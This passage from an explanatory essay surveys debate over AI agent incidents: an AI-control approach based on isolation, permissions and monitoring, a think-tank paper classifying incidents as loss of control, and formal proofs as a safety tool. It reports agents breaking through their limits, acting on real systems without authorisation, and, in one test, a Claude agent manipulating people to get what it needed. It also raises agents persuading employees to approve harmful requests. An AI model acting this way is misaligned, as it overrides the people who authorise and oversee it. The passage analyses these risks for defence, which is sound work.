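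In their September 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan try to combine the two views. They consider the incidents primarily a security problem, and would spend the next dollar on AI control before alignment. Control uses measures such as isolation, restricted permissions and monitoring to keep an agent within limits even if its goals are wrong. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They want society to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

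Kapoor and Narayanan think companies need more than the security methods of 30 years ago. They call for three kinds of investment: research into controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing techniques into usable tools, and changes inside companies to make sure staff use those tools. The first requires computer scientists, the second mostly requires engineers, and the third is a job for management. Kapoor and Narayanan also want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

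In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. Both admissions weaken the case for leaving risk management to the companies. The UK institute's findings also challenge their preference for control, because monitoring is an important part of it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough. If monitoring keeps getting harder, the agents' goals will matter more, and the incidents will look more like the alignment failure that safety researchers describe.

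*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, classifies three of the incidents as loss of control because agents broke through their limits and acted on real systems without specific authorisation. It puts them at the second level of the institute's scale. In one, a test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted, a Claude agent manipulated people to get what it needed.

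*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) rejects that description. It argues that a truly general intelligence would stop and question an instruction when the results became absurd, as people can. On this view, language models only continue a story that someone else started, so the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence and not a will of their own. Yudkowsky would dispute the premise, since he thinks a system could understand exactly what people want and still prefer something else. The disagreement makes little difference to Hugging Face, because a company whose agent can't question a harmful plan needs outside controls at least as much as one whose agent chose the plan.

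### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Some researchers hope to replace uncertain tests with proof. In a computer-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks that each one follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions no matter who wrote the proof, so people can safely use one from an AI system they do not trust.

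In 2026, AI became much better at proving that software meets its specification, which could make safer software much cheaper. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. If AI can do similar work in days, companies could afford proofs for the software that isolates their AI agents and enforces the agents' permissions. Most companies now only test this software.

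Proving something about the AI model itself is much harder. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, giving up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 1 followed by 90 zeros. Their method avoided checking most of them, but a large language model has millions of units. The properties were also easy to define, such as which warning the network should give when another aircraft is far away.

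In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a more general approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier would approve a dose only with a valid proof that it met this requirement, so developers would not have to understand how the AI chose the dose.

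The guarantee would still fail if the patient's body did not behave like the model, for instance after unexpected exercise. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the world model and the specification also need careful checking. A drug pump involves a few measurable quantities, but a general-purpose agent can affect almost anything, and nobody has a mathematical model of how people, companies and governments would react to it.

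Specifications can be wrong even for simple programs. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. An AI system searching for the program that is easiest to prove correct might well choose this one. To rule it out, the company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

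Experts make subtler mistakes of the same kind. Researchers had proved important security properties of the procedure that sets up a protected Wi-Fi connection. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a used encryption key, which exposed data sent over the connection. The proof correctly established that the key stayed secret and that attackers could not forge the procedure's messages, but neither property requires a device to install each key only once.

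To prove that an AI system will stay under control, people would have to define terms such as "harm" and "human control" precisely enough for a computer to check. The proof would not cover anything the definitions left out, however good AI became at proving things. Yudkowsky thinks mathematics cannot prove an AI system safe even in principle, and complains that people wrongly believe MIRI once planned such a proof.

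Proofs are more useful to developers when they cover narrower claims. Developers could prove that an agent's software never sends a file outside the company without a valid approval, or that the agent cannot change its own permissions. Even these proofs assume that the hardware works as described. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs steal secrets from a computer's memory even if the software was correct. The proofs also would not cover an agent that persuaded an employee to approve a harmful request, so the company would still have to find out whether its agents try to do that.
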